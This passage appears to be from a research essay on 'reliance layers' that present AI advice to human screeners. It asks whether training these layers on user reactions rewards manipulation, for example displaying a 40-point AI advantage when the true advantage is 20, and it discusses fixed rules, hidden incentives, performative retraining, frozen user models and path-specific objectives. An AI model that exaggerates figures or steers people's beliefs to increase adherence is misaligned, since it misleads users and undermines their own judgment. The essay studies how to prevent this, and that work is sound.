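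Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses guilt trips and peer pressure, which people often recognize while giving in to them. Noggle himself thinks manipulators try to get someone to make a mistake, such as holding a false belief or feeling an inappropriate emotion. By that standard, a display of 40 is manipulative if the vendor expects screeners to take it at face value. If everyone knew that 40 only meant "the AI is better", it would mislead nobody, just as a clock set five minutes fast doesn't mislead a household that knows about it.

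Michael Klenk's account raises the strongest objection to reaction-trained systems. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Klenk argues that manipulators are careless about reasons. They choose a method because it works, not because it helps the other person see the reasons for a belief or action. A layer trained on final accuracy fits this description almost exactly, because its score rewards any display that produces right decisions, whether or not it helps the screener understand why they are right. Full disclosure wouldn't change that, and even a true number could count as manipulative if training selected it only for its effect.

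One objection is that this criticism is too broad. Road engineers also test which signs make drivers slow down, and this isn't usually considered manipulation. But their tests are meant to help drivers notice a real bend in the road. A sign that showed every bend as twice as sharp as it is would be closer to the layer's 40, and drivers might well object to it.

Philosophers developed these accounts for people, who have aims. Applying them to a reliance layer means looking at either the vendor's aims or the training score, which can conflict. A vendor may sincerely want to inform screeners and still choose a score that rewards a false 40. Noggle's account would then probably not count the vendor as manipulative, even though the screener would be no better informed.

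Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants its language model to behave, contains a more practical test. It is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset them if they learned of it. This test is more demanding than a label because it concerns how people would react to a full account of the method.

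For the screener, the full account would be that the layer doubles the AI's lead because doing so makes people follow the AI more readily. If the vendor scored the layer on adherence, she would have good reason to be upset, since it displays 40 even where the AI is worse than she is. If the vendor scored it on her own goals, she might not mind, because on images like these she is right 80% of the time instead of 70%. The test therefore identifies influence that people wouldn't accept, but a false display can still pass it. Anthropic doesn't rely on the test alone, since the constitution also requires Claude to avoid creating false impressions and to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. A 40 presented as a measurement would fail those requirements even if the screener approved of it.

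The test also needs someone who knows how the influence works. A language model may be able to describe what it is trying to do, but a small network that outputs a number can't, so the vendor would have to investigate and answer instead. A vendor might skip this and use complaints to measure whether people are upset. If those complaints became part of the training score, the layer would learn to avoid influence that people object to, but not influence they fail to notice.

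## Do fixed rules remove the incentive?

Complaints can become part of a layer's training score only if the vendor keeps training the layer. A vendor could instead write a rule for when to follow the AI and leave it unchanged. A fixed rule has no training score, but whether it removes the incentive to steer depends on how the vendor arrived at the rule.

### Fixed rules and frozen policies

One possible rule is "follow the AI when its confidence exceeds your measured accuracy on this type of case". If the AI reports 80% confidence on an image and the screener has been right on 60% of such images, the layer recommends following the AI. The 60% comes from answers she gave before seeing the AI's, so neither number depends on how she reacts to advice.

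There are only two possible answers, so when she and the AI disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. Over many disagreements, whichever of them is more accurate on those images will be right more often. The rule is still approximate, because it compares the AI's confidence on one image with her average accuracy over all images of that type. Suppose some images are so blurry that the AI reports 55% confidence and she is right on only 50% of them. If her average for the type is 60%, she keeps her own answer under the rule, even though the AI is more accurate on those images.

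A frozen policy doesn't change in use either, but it was produced by training. Suppose the vendor trains a layer on screeners' final accuracy until it displays 40 for a true advantage of 20 points, and then stops training. The layer will still display 40 to every later user.

Freezing a policy leaves in place the influence of the process that created it, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it count together as an agent. The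 same applies to most policies produced by reinforcement learning.

They also use this kind of adaptation to test whether influence is goal-directed. With the more skeptical screeners of the earlier example, the frozen layer would still display 40, but the vendor's training would have produced a layer that displays 60. The influence is therefore goal-directed, and the goal lies in the training. By contrast, designers who derived the fixed rule from the two accuracies would have written the same rule however skeptical the screeners were. If their rule happens to make people follow the AI more, that effect is accidental, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

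A fixed rule has no score, so it can't contain the path from choice to score that a control incentive requires. The path can still run through the selection process, which is whatever chooses, tunes or replaces a system from outside. Examples include retraining, a design team's decisions, and an A/B test, in which a vendor gives two versions to random groups of users and keeps the one with better results.

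### How selection brings an incentive back

A selection process can restore an incentive that the system being selected had not been following. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if a behavior would improve performance but the learner acts as though it wouldn't.

One of their tests adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The researchers trained learners only on the current round's reward, which should teach them to defect, and ordinary learners almost always defected.

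The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning a learner's settings. Several learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Here the program ranked learners by their reward in a single round, so the performance measure stayed the same, but the learners now often cooperated. One likely reason is that a learner inclined to cooperate had probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raised its current reward and made the program more likely to copy it. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

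This can also happen without selection. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it optimized only the current reward and had no outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where a small neural network predicts which articles users will click. Seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Selection among 20 learners improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. For a given level of accuracy, selection increased these changes only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers built the changes in interests into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can amplify them.

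They tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so another learner would collect the benefit of any investment. This largely worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

Krueger and colleagues observe that in practice "incentives are often hidden rather than removed". The same could be true of a vendor that uses only fixed rules. If its design team reviews the results every quarter and keeps the rule with the highest adherence, the team is doing what the outer loop did. Customers could have the same effect. If hospitals renew contracts for products whose advice their staff follow, the products that stay on the market will tend to be persuasive, even if no vendor studied users' reactions.

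### Picking the best of 20 rules

Information theory limits how much a selection can convey about people's reactions. A choice among N fixed options carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 20 rules, that is

log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit for choosing among training runs of a language model. Picking one of eight runs, for example, conveys at most three bits about the correct answers. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) applies the same measure to an analyst who reports the most striking of many results. If the analyst decides which result to report before seeing the data, the choice conveys no information about the data.

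Continuous retraining can take in far more information than a choice among fixed rules. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), the useful information in reinforcement learning lies entirely in the reward, which carries at most one bit per answer if it only marks the answer right or wrong. A layer retrained on 10,000 final decisions could therefore take in up to 10,000 bits about them, over 2,000 times as much as a choice among 20 rules. The real figure would be lower, because many of those outcomes are predictable.

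But a few bits can have a large effect. Mao and colleagues note that a single bit can be enough to select a perfect candidate over a poor one. Morris and colleagues raised a language model's score on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits.

Suppose a vendor writes 20 rules for displaying the AI's advantage over the screener. Each rule multiplies the true advantage by a fixed factor, from 0.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, and displays the result up to a maximum of 40 points. A factor of 1.0 displays the true advantage. The vendor tests all 20 rules on screeners and keeps the one that leads to the highest final accuracy. On images where the true advantage is 20 points, final accuracy is 70% with a factor of 1.0 and 80% with a factor of 2.0, so the vendor keeps 2.0. This rule never changes in use, but on these images it displays 40 points, just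 as the reaction-trained layer does.

The rule has few bits, which limits how closely it can fit people's reactions across different images. When the AI is ahead by only 2 points, the reaction-trained layer displays 40, but the winning rule displays 4.

Repeated rounds can close this gap. Suppose that in each round the vendor writes 20 new candidates by multiplying the last winner's factor by 0.1 to 2.0. If the screeners see both kinds of image, the factor with the highest expected accuracy rises to 4, then 8, then 16. In the fifth round, all factors of 20 or more tie for the best, and an advantage of 2 points is shown as 40. The five rounds carry at most about 22 bits, but they reproduce the reaction-trained layer's display. This depends on the candidates changing, since a rule chosen from the original 20 could never carry more than 4.3 bits, however many rounds the vendor ran.

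In practice, random variation would slow this down. On the 2-point images, raising the factor from 2 to 4 increases accuracy from 60.2% to 60.4%, and a vendor would need more than 900,000 decisions with each version to detect that reliably. Selecting on adherence is much easier. The same change makes the screener follow the AI in 20% of disagreements instead of 10%, and a vendor would need only about 200 disagreements per version to detect that.

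The 4.3 bits also exclude any information used to choose the list of candidates. If a designer includes a factor of 2.0 because earlier studies found that people give AI advice too little weight, the designer has used reaction data before the test begins. Designers who see all 20 test results also learn more than which rule won, and can use the extra information to write the next list.

A vendor can reduce the information further by choosing at random among the best few rules. By Russo and Zou's calculation, picking one of the top five out of 20 equally promising rules uses only 2 bits. Their results also imply that if 20 rules are equally good and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1 point, the top scorer's measured accuracy can exceed its true accuracy by up to 2.4 points on average. The vendor would have to test that rule again on new users to learn whether it helps.

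### Written rules in an experiment

Mozannar and colleagues tested both written rules and displayed recommendations on real people. For the traffic-light task, they derived the rules from 25 people's earlier decisions. New participants then had a training session, or onboarding, with a lesson on each of ten groups of images. In each lesson, they judged an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw a description of the group, advice to use or ignore the AI for that group, and how accurate people and the AI were on it.

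The table shows how often participants were right. All of them also received general information about the AI's accuracy.

| What participants received besides the AI's answers | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Onboarding and displayed recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Displayed recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

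Only the gain from onboarding on traffic lights was statistically significant compared with the first row (p = 0.042). Adding recommendations to the onboarding lengthened traffic-light decisions from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds without improving accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, recommendations alone added about six seconds, and the evidence that they lowered accuracy is weak (p = 0.10). Mozannar and colleagues think onboarding made no difference on these questions partly because the AI's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to doubt it.

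The recommendations may still have changed what people did. After onboarding, participants clicked the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of the traffic-light images without recommendations and 66.5% with them. If that difference is real, the recommendations greatly increased reliance without improving decisions. But the difference is hard to explain, because people who saw recommendations without onboarding clicked the button only 21.4% of the time.

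These rules still depend partly on reaction data. The algorithm looks for groups of images where the advice would prevent the most errors compared with what people had done on their own, so people's habits help determine which groups the lessons cover. But those habits don't determine the advice for a given group, because "use the AI" scores higher than "ignore the AI" whenever the AI makes fewer mistakes there than unaided people do. If participants had trusted the AI more, the lessons would have been different but still true. This influence is much weaker than choosing a factor of 2.0, although a selection of true facts can also mislead, as Guo and Spiess show with their naive reader.

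### When a fixed rule answers the objection

A fixed rule answers the relocation objection if its designers derive it from stated quantities, choose it without data on people's reactions, and never use such data to revise it.

If a rule states its quantities, anyone with the records can recompute a recommendation and would easily notice a factor of 2.0. But even a short rule, such as "follow the AI when its confidence exceeds your measured accuracy on this type of case", leaves its designers to decide what counts as a type, how many past answers to include and what to recommend in a tie. Five such yes-or-no decisions make 32 possible versions, more than the 20 in the example, so the designers need to settle them before they see how users respond.

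Designers who choose the rules without data on how users react can still use records of how often a person is right alone, because those answers came before any recommendation. Records of which wording or threshold made people follow the AI are reaction data, so designers can't use them.

The ban on revisions is probably the hardest condition to keep, because a vendor can't avoid hearing complaints and seeing sales figures. The vendor could announce in advance which events will lead to a revision, such as a measured change in the AI's accuracy. Publishing this rule doesn't by itself stop steering, but it would let outsiders check whether the vendor followed it.

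A rule that meets all three conditions still changes what people believe about the AI, but this is side-effect influence because the rule wasn't selected for changing those beliefs.

### What happens when users or the AI change

The vendor gives up the benefits of steering along with the risks. If a screener reacts too weakly to an accurate figure of 20, her accuracy stays at 70%, whereas an overstated figure would have raised it to 80%.

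A fixed rule can also go out of date. Suppose the screener improves with experience from 60% to 85%, but the rule still uses the old figure. It will recommend an AI that is right 80% of the time, and if she follows that recommendation, she will make five fewer correct decisions per 100 images than she would on her own. The vendor can avoid this by updating her measured accuracy while keeping the formula fixed. Estimating that accuracy to within 5 points takes about 370 images of each type with known answers, so the rule will have little data for new users and rare types of image.

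Another problem with updating is that a screener who expects advice may put less effort into her first answer. Her measured accuracy would then fall, the rule would recommend the AI more often, and she might try even less. The rule is not rewarded for this cycle, but the vendor would still have to watch for it, for example by having her judge some images with no AI available.

The same formula can work with a new version of the AI if that version gives calibrated confidence reports, but rules that people have memorized are harder to replace. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used worked examples to teach people when to rely on a question-answering AI. Only about half correctly identified where the AI tended to fail, and those who did performed better afterward. The paper notes that a person's mental model of the AI has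 to change whenever the AI does. A vendor that updates its AI every few months would have to retrain its users each time or leave them with outdated rules.

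## Can the layer learn who is right instead of how people react?

A fixed rule compares the AI's confidence with a person's average accuracy on a broad type of case. A trained layer can compare the AI and the person case by case and keep learning as both change. If it is trained to predict whether the AI or the person working alone is more accurate, it doesn't need records of how people respond to advice.

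### A score that ignores the response

To train such a layer, a vendor needs past cases that include the AI's answer, the person's answer before seeing it, and the truth. On questions with two possible answers, the layer learns to predict who is right when the AI and the person disagree. The screener's data provide 44 such disagreements, labeled by who was right: 32 "AI" and 12 "screener". The layer looks for features that distinguish the two groups, such as blur. If it finds none, it can still report that the AI is right in 73% of these disagreements.

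The recommendation affects the screener, but its score doesn't depend on her response:

recommendation → screener's belief → final answer

recommendation → score ← who was right

Nothing she does after seeing the recommendation changes who was right, so the layer has no control incentive over her beliefs or her decision on that case. The same is true of a layer scored on predicting the AI's advantage. A proper scoring rule also removes any incentive to exaggerate, since reporting 90% when the true chance is 73% lowers the expected score.

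Learning to defer uses the same comparison to decide who handles the case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* gives the standard loss, in which r is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if the AI answers it:

loss = (1 − r) × [AI wrong] + r × [person wrong]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The expected loss is lowest when the system passes on a case if and only if

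Pr(person right | case) ≥ Pr(AI right | case)

If the AI has a 55% chance of being right about a blurry image and the screener has a 70% chance, the screener gets the image. Nobody has to persuade her, because there is no recommendation to accept or reject. But the standard method uses one loss to train both the classifier and the component that hands over cases, and researchers have since had to address miscalibration in such systems. This is another reason to train the two separately, as Noti and Chen did.

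### Noti and Chen's experiment

Noti and Chen trained their advising component on a label of this kind. They started with 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made, without any AI, about whether defendants would violate the terms of their release. They labeled each prediction 1 if the algorithm's risk estimate was closer than the person's to the outcome, and 0 otherwise. About a third got a 1. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the label from the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's prediction.

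They tested the result on 1,096 online participants, who each predicted the risk for 50 defendants. Participants made a first prediction alone, and the five groups differed in when they then saw the algorithm's estimate. The score is 1 minus the squared error. Influence is how far people moved from their first prediction toward the estimate, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Group | When participants saw the estimate | Correct decisions on whether to advise | Score | Influence |
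|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| Random | At random, in at most about 30% of cases | 58.4% | 0.755 | 77% |
| Always | In every case | 42.0% | 0.770 | 32% |
| Learned | When the layer predicted that the algorithm was closer | 74.1% | 0.781 | 81% |
| Omniscient | Exactly when the algorithm was closer | 100% | 0.825 | 79% |

The learned layer had a small but statistically significant advantage over constant advice. People who used the layer did about as well as the algorithm alone, which scored 0.80. When errors are not squared, they did slightly better than the algorithm (0.62 against 0.60).

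The label records which estimate was closer to the outcome but ignores how much closer it was, a flaw unrelated to how people react. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%, the participant predicts 30% and the algorithm predicts 20%. The algorithm is closer whenever the defendant complies, which happens 70% of the time, but its average squared error is larger (0.22 against 0.21). Since about 70% of the defendants in the data complied, the label tends to favor the lower estimate.

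This may explain why participants with the learned layer gave low-risk ratings to 51% of the defendants who went on to violate their terms, compared with 42% for participants who always saw the estimate. Participants with the learned layer also raised fewer false alarms (23% against 38%). A vendor could fix the flaw by training the layer to predict the difference in squared error, which still requires no data on how people react.

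### Influence that the training did not reward

Selective advice had more than twice the influence of constant advice, moving participants 81% of the way toward the advice rather than 32%. The training can't have selected for influence, because Noti and Chen fixed the labels before any participant saw the layer's advice. In a system trained on people's reactions, the same increase would look like successful steering. Participants in the random group still moved 77% of the way, although that group had no learned policy and the instructions said that chance decided when advice appeared.

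The quality of the advice can't explain the difference between the random group and the group that always saw the estimate, since the random group received advice on randomly chosen cases. Noti and Chen attribute at least part of the difference to scarcity. Within the random group, participants who happened to get less advice gave it more weight (a correlation of −0.29). Presentation may have contributed too, because the selective groups received their advice from an "algorithmic assistant".

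The two selective groups also saw different wording. Participants in the learned-layer group read that their prediction was "likely to have high error", while those in the random group saw only the estimate. The experiment therefore can't show whether good timing made advice more influential, and the difference between 77% and 81% was not significant.

Influence can do harm even when nobody rewarded it. In the random group, about half of the advice appeared when the participant's own prediction was at least as accurate as the algorithm's, compared with about a third with the learned layer. A vendor that noticed the scarcity effect could also exploit it by withholding some good advice to make the rest more persuasive. A layer trained on people's reactions over many cases might learn to do the same, but a layer scored on who was right would lose points for withholding good advice.

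### Three ways to use an estimate of the person's accuracy

Ma and colleagues estimated the person's chance of being right from only 20 earlier decisions. Their participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. A program fitted a decision tree to each participant's answers and turned it into if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For a new case, the system found the 10 most similar past cases with known answers, used the rules to predict what the participant would have said about each, and calculated the share of right answers. Less similar cases counted for less:

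weight = 2 / (2 + distance)

The rest of the weight was treated as a 50% chance of being right, so a past case at distance 2 counted as 0.75 of a right answer if the rules got it right and 0.25 if they didn't.

In a test with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted about 81% of their later decisions. When either the person or the AI was right, but not both, comparing the person's estimated chance of being right with the AI's confidence identified the correct one in 76% of cases. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70% identified the correct one in 67%.

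Ma and colleagues then compared three ways of using the estimate, in an experiment with 289 participants:

| What participants received | Right decisions | Compared with AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | |
| AI's answer and calibrated confidence | 72.0% | |
| Both chances displayed, with a sentence stating whose is higher | 75.8% | p = 0.078 |
| A change in the order of steps | 76.7% | p = 0.027 |
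| AI's answer hidden when the person's chance is higher | 75.4% | p = 0.078 |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time. All three versions did better than either the AI or unaided people, mainly because participants accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI.

A quarter of the people who saw the estimate reported ignoring it, and some doubted that a system could know how good they were. Hiding some of the AI's answers seemed to make people skeptical of the ones they did see.

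The version that changed the order of steps showed the AI's answer immediately when the AI was more likely to be right, and otherwise asked people to answer first. Ma and colleagues chose this design to exploit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Their estimate of who is right uses no data on how people react, but they relied on research about reactions to decide how to present it. Training the layer to predict who is right therefore doesn't reward it for steering people, but designers can still steer them through the interface.

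### When working with the AI changes the person

Advice on one case can still change how well a person does alone on later ones. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people's first predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62% of cases with the learned layer and 52% without advice. The improvement was much weaker when measured against what the defendants did.

People who always saw the algorithm's estimate also began to imitate it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and these participants predicted zero in only 2% of their first predictions, compared with 10.5% among participants without advice. Those zero predictions had been more accurate than people's average prediction. If a vendor collected new "unaided" answers from participants who always saw the estimate, those answers would partly reflect the algorithm's influence.

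The evidence on whether doctors lose skill from using AI is mixed. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced an AI detector for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was not randomized, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before, during and after a period with AI. It found no significant change in unaided detection, though with so few doctors it could have missed a moderate one.

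*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how skill could decline without any incentive to cause it. In its mathematical model, people improve by practicing, lose skill when they delegate, and delegate more when the AI does better than they do. The two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. With the paper's default settings, a person who starts out as skilled as the AI ends up fully dependent if they initially delegate more than a third of their tasks. A layer that accurately recommends whoever is better would encourage this kind of delegation. The model assumes that practice eventually leads to perfect skill, so it probably overstates the harm from delegating.

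### Retraining on data the layer has influenced

If the layer changes people's skill, retraining feeds that change back into its recommendations. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of models that influence the data they later train on. Suppose the screener starts at 60% accuracy and loses one point for every four points of AI advantage the layer displays. Displaying a 20-point advantage lowers her accuracy to 55%, so the true advantage becomes 25 points. The retrained layer displays 25, and her accuracy falls a little further. Eventually the advantage settles at about 26.7 points and her accuracy at about 53.3%.

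Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. For squared error, this means that raising the displayed figure by one point must change the true figure by less than one point. At the stable point, the display is accurate and continues to match new data, even though the layer itself caused 6.7 points of the advantage. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares such points to echo chambers.

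They also explain when this feedback becomes an incentive. A new model can improve its score after deployment in two ways:

improvement = better fit to current data + gain from changing the data

They call the first part learning and the second steering. Ordinary retraining fits each version to existing data, so it rewards only learning. A vendor that tries several layers for months and keeps the one with the best score also rewards steering. When the screener is right 60% of the time, a layer that always recommends the AI is correct in 73% of her disagreements with the AI. If her accuracy falls to 53.3%, the same layer is correct in 78%. A layer that reduced her skill could therefore get the best score without predicting any better.

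Scoring over a long period can have the same effect within a single system. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system on total accuracy over a working session, using simulated experts who tired with every case they received. The path to the score then runs through the person again:

handing over a case → fatigue → later accuracy → score

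This gives the system an incentive to save the expert's energy for cases that need it. Most experts would welcome that, but it is still a control incentive over the expert's condition, and it exists even though the system gives no advice.

By contrast, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* presents a system that tracks changes in an expert's accuracy without being rewarded for causing them, because the simulated experts' accuracy depends only on time, which the system cannot affect. Tracking these changes raised accuracy in image classification by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over a system that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. In use, though, such a system observes the expert's accuracy only on the cases it hands over, so if it rarely hands over any, it can't detect that a tired expert has recovered.

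A vendor can limit these problems by scoring each case separately and regularly having some people work without the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a quantity to track for this purpose, the effect of past exposure to an algorithm on people's unaided decisions.

The vendor also needs a source of truth that the layer can't influence. If it records the screener's final answer as the truth, any recommendation that convinces her counts as correct, and the layer is again learning from how she reacts. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, 2024) studies a similar loop, in which human decisions made with a model's help become training data for its next version, and finds that the process can settle at different levels of performance. Courts have a related problem, since nobody learns whether a jailed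 defendant would have complied. Noti and Chen avoided it by using only defendants whom judges had released.

### What the accuracy target gives up

People often ignore accurate advice, which gives designers a reason to return to data on how people react. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes the probability that a person follows a recommendation in the model that decides what to recommend and when. *When not to help* (2025) also models whether the user will follow the advice. Such methods can avoid pointless interruptions, but they make the score depend on the person's response again.

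No study has directly compared learning who is right with learning how people react, using the same people and the same information, so we can only estimate how much a layer would lose without reaction data. For a layer that only shows or hides advice, the loss is probably small. In Noti and Chen's task the outcome is either 0 or 1, so any move toward a more accurate estimate reduces a person's error. Whether advice helps therefore depends on whether it is closer to the outcome than the person's own estimate, except when people overreact or move away from the advice. They did neither in 86% of the advised predictions. Reaction data would matter more if the layer could advise on only a few cases and had to find those where advice helps most.

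A layer that can choose its words or numbers loses more accuracy when it isn't trained on people's reactions, because it could also have gained by persuading them. The loss is 10 points in the screener example, but Giacchetta and colleagues' email study and Kong and colleagues' simulation with GPT-4o suggest only about 3. With Noti and Chen's learned layer, people moved 81% of the way toward the advice. Pushing them the rest of the way would have helped in 24 of every 100 cases and made no difference or done harm in 13. Ma and colleagues' three versions, which weren't trained on reactions, gained 3.4 to 4.7 points over showing the AI's confidence.

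Better predictions of who is right may help more than persuasion. The omniscient layer raised the score by 0.106 over no advice, and the learned layer raised it by 0.062, or 58% as much. Both layers had the same target, so the learned layer fell short because it often misjudged who was closer. Better data could close some of the gap without giving the layer an incentive to steer people.

The greatest harm may be to people's learning. Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model an algorithm that chooses which facts a person considers. If its objective gives enough weight to future decisions, the algorithm allows some errors now to teach the person which facts matter. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) proves that an AI that varies its recommendations too little can do arbitrarily worse in the long run than one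 that varies them at first. In the paper's example, a doctor whose AI always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures never finds out what she could have learned from oxygen readings. Scoring a layer one case at a time gives it no credit for teaching her, but rewarding that teaching would again give the layer an incentive to change what she believes.

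## Can reactions be used without rewarding influence over beliefs?

A vendor could use data on people's reactions to learn which advice they ignore, misread or find too slow to use. AI safety researchers have proposed three ways to score a system without rewarding it for changing what people believe. They had news feeds and question-answering systems in mind, and the proposals work differently for a reliance layer, whose purpose is to change what someone believes about the AI.

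### A frozen model of the user

For the social media feed that maximizes clicks, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing real clicks in the score with predicted ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, which the designers freeze:

posts → user's changed opinions

posts → predicted clicks ← model of the user's original opinions

The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the score, so the feed no longer has an incentive to control them. The feed still does best by choosing posts that the original user would like.

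A comment under *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a critique of this idea, gives an example where the idea helps. A feed suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click on a cat post 50% of the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five panda posts therefore earn 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 1. A frozen model would give every panda post a 40% chance and predict only 0.7 clicks for the series, so the feed would show cats.

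Everitt and colleagues add that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effects of earlier posts. Designers could train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one shown. The same commenter notes that learning from one post per user would give designers far less data.

Designers usually fit such models to records of how people responded to past recommendations. In that case, Kenton and colleagues argue, the feed still influences people in a goal-directed way. If people began to react differently to posts, the records would change, which would change the fitted model and then the feed's choice of posts. The diagram omits this chain because it shows what the score depends on but not how the designers arrived at the formula for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if that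 formula and every other part except the system's own policy would stay the same when people's reactions changed.

A reliance layer has the same problem. If a vendor fits a user model to records of the earlier screeners' reactions, a layer trained on that model will display 40, or 60 if the records come from the more skeptical screeners. Freezing the model keeps the layer from adapting to later changes in people's reactions, but it doesn't remove the existing overstatement. Neither does collecting only one reaction per screener, since overstating the advantage helps even on a single image.

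In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A third model played a fixed audience of 20 different people who chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the first two models on the winning messages. Misleading product claims rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% of one model's pitches and from 2.3% to as much as 2.6% of the other's. Disinformation in social media posts nearly tripled with one model, to 4.8%, but fell with the other. These shares are small, but most kinds of harmful content increased, even when the researchers told the models to be truthful.

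Nobody could gradually polarize this simulated audience, but it could still prefer a message with a false claim. Its preferences also carried over to real people, who chose one trained model's pitches over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. Simulated users are also becoming more lifelike. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains them to write responses that a judge can't distinguish from a real user's. A simulator that good would probably also react to an overstated advantage as real users do.

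### Beliefs that change along with something else

Armstrong and Gorman's own objection applies even when the model accurately describes the original user. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. Losing makes the player overrate the mace, but it also teaches them how to use one. To discourage this tactic, the designers score the matching system on what the player would buy if they kept their initial ranking of the weapons.

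The system has no data on players who learned to use the mace without also overrating it, so it can't determine which of the two changes leads to the purchase. If its model attributes purchases to the new skill, predicted sales stay high after the designers reset the ranking, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces. A few players may show one change without the other, but they are likely to be unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks. The system might then apply what it learned from these players to everyone.

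Similarly, a display of 40 might lead the screener to trust the AI more and spend longer reading its explanations. If the vendor freezes only her trust, the user model may attribute her higher accuracy to the extra reading, and the layer will still display 40.

A researcher who worked on the original proposal replied that removing a control incentive was never meant to rule out side effects. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse than side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating people.

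### Scoring as if beliefs had followed a baseline

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the frozen model into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer first chooses what to protect. Farquhar et al. recommend protecting anything "delicate", meaning that its good states are hard to define and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are one of their examples.

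The designer then chooses a baseline for how the protected variable would develop without the system's influence. The baseline can be what would happen under a default policy that the designer trusts, a simple rule for how the variable usually changes, or just its present value. A frozen user model is an example of the last kind. Finally, the designer trains the system on a path-specific objective:

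score of an action = the result if the system takes that action but the protected variable follows the baseline

Everything except the protected variable responds to the action as it normally would.

They first tested this on a simple task in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The researchers then protected the person's position by computing the score as if the person were still on the path. The short way now counted as blocked whatever the agent did, so the agent took the long way.

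The agent still responded to changes it had no incentive to cause. In another version, it acted at random 10% of the time and sometimes pushed the person by accident. When this happened, it took the short way, since the person was no longer blocking it. A reliance layer of this kind could account for how much a screener already trusts the AI, but would gain nothing by changing that trust.

### What would be left for a reliance layer to optimize

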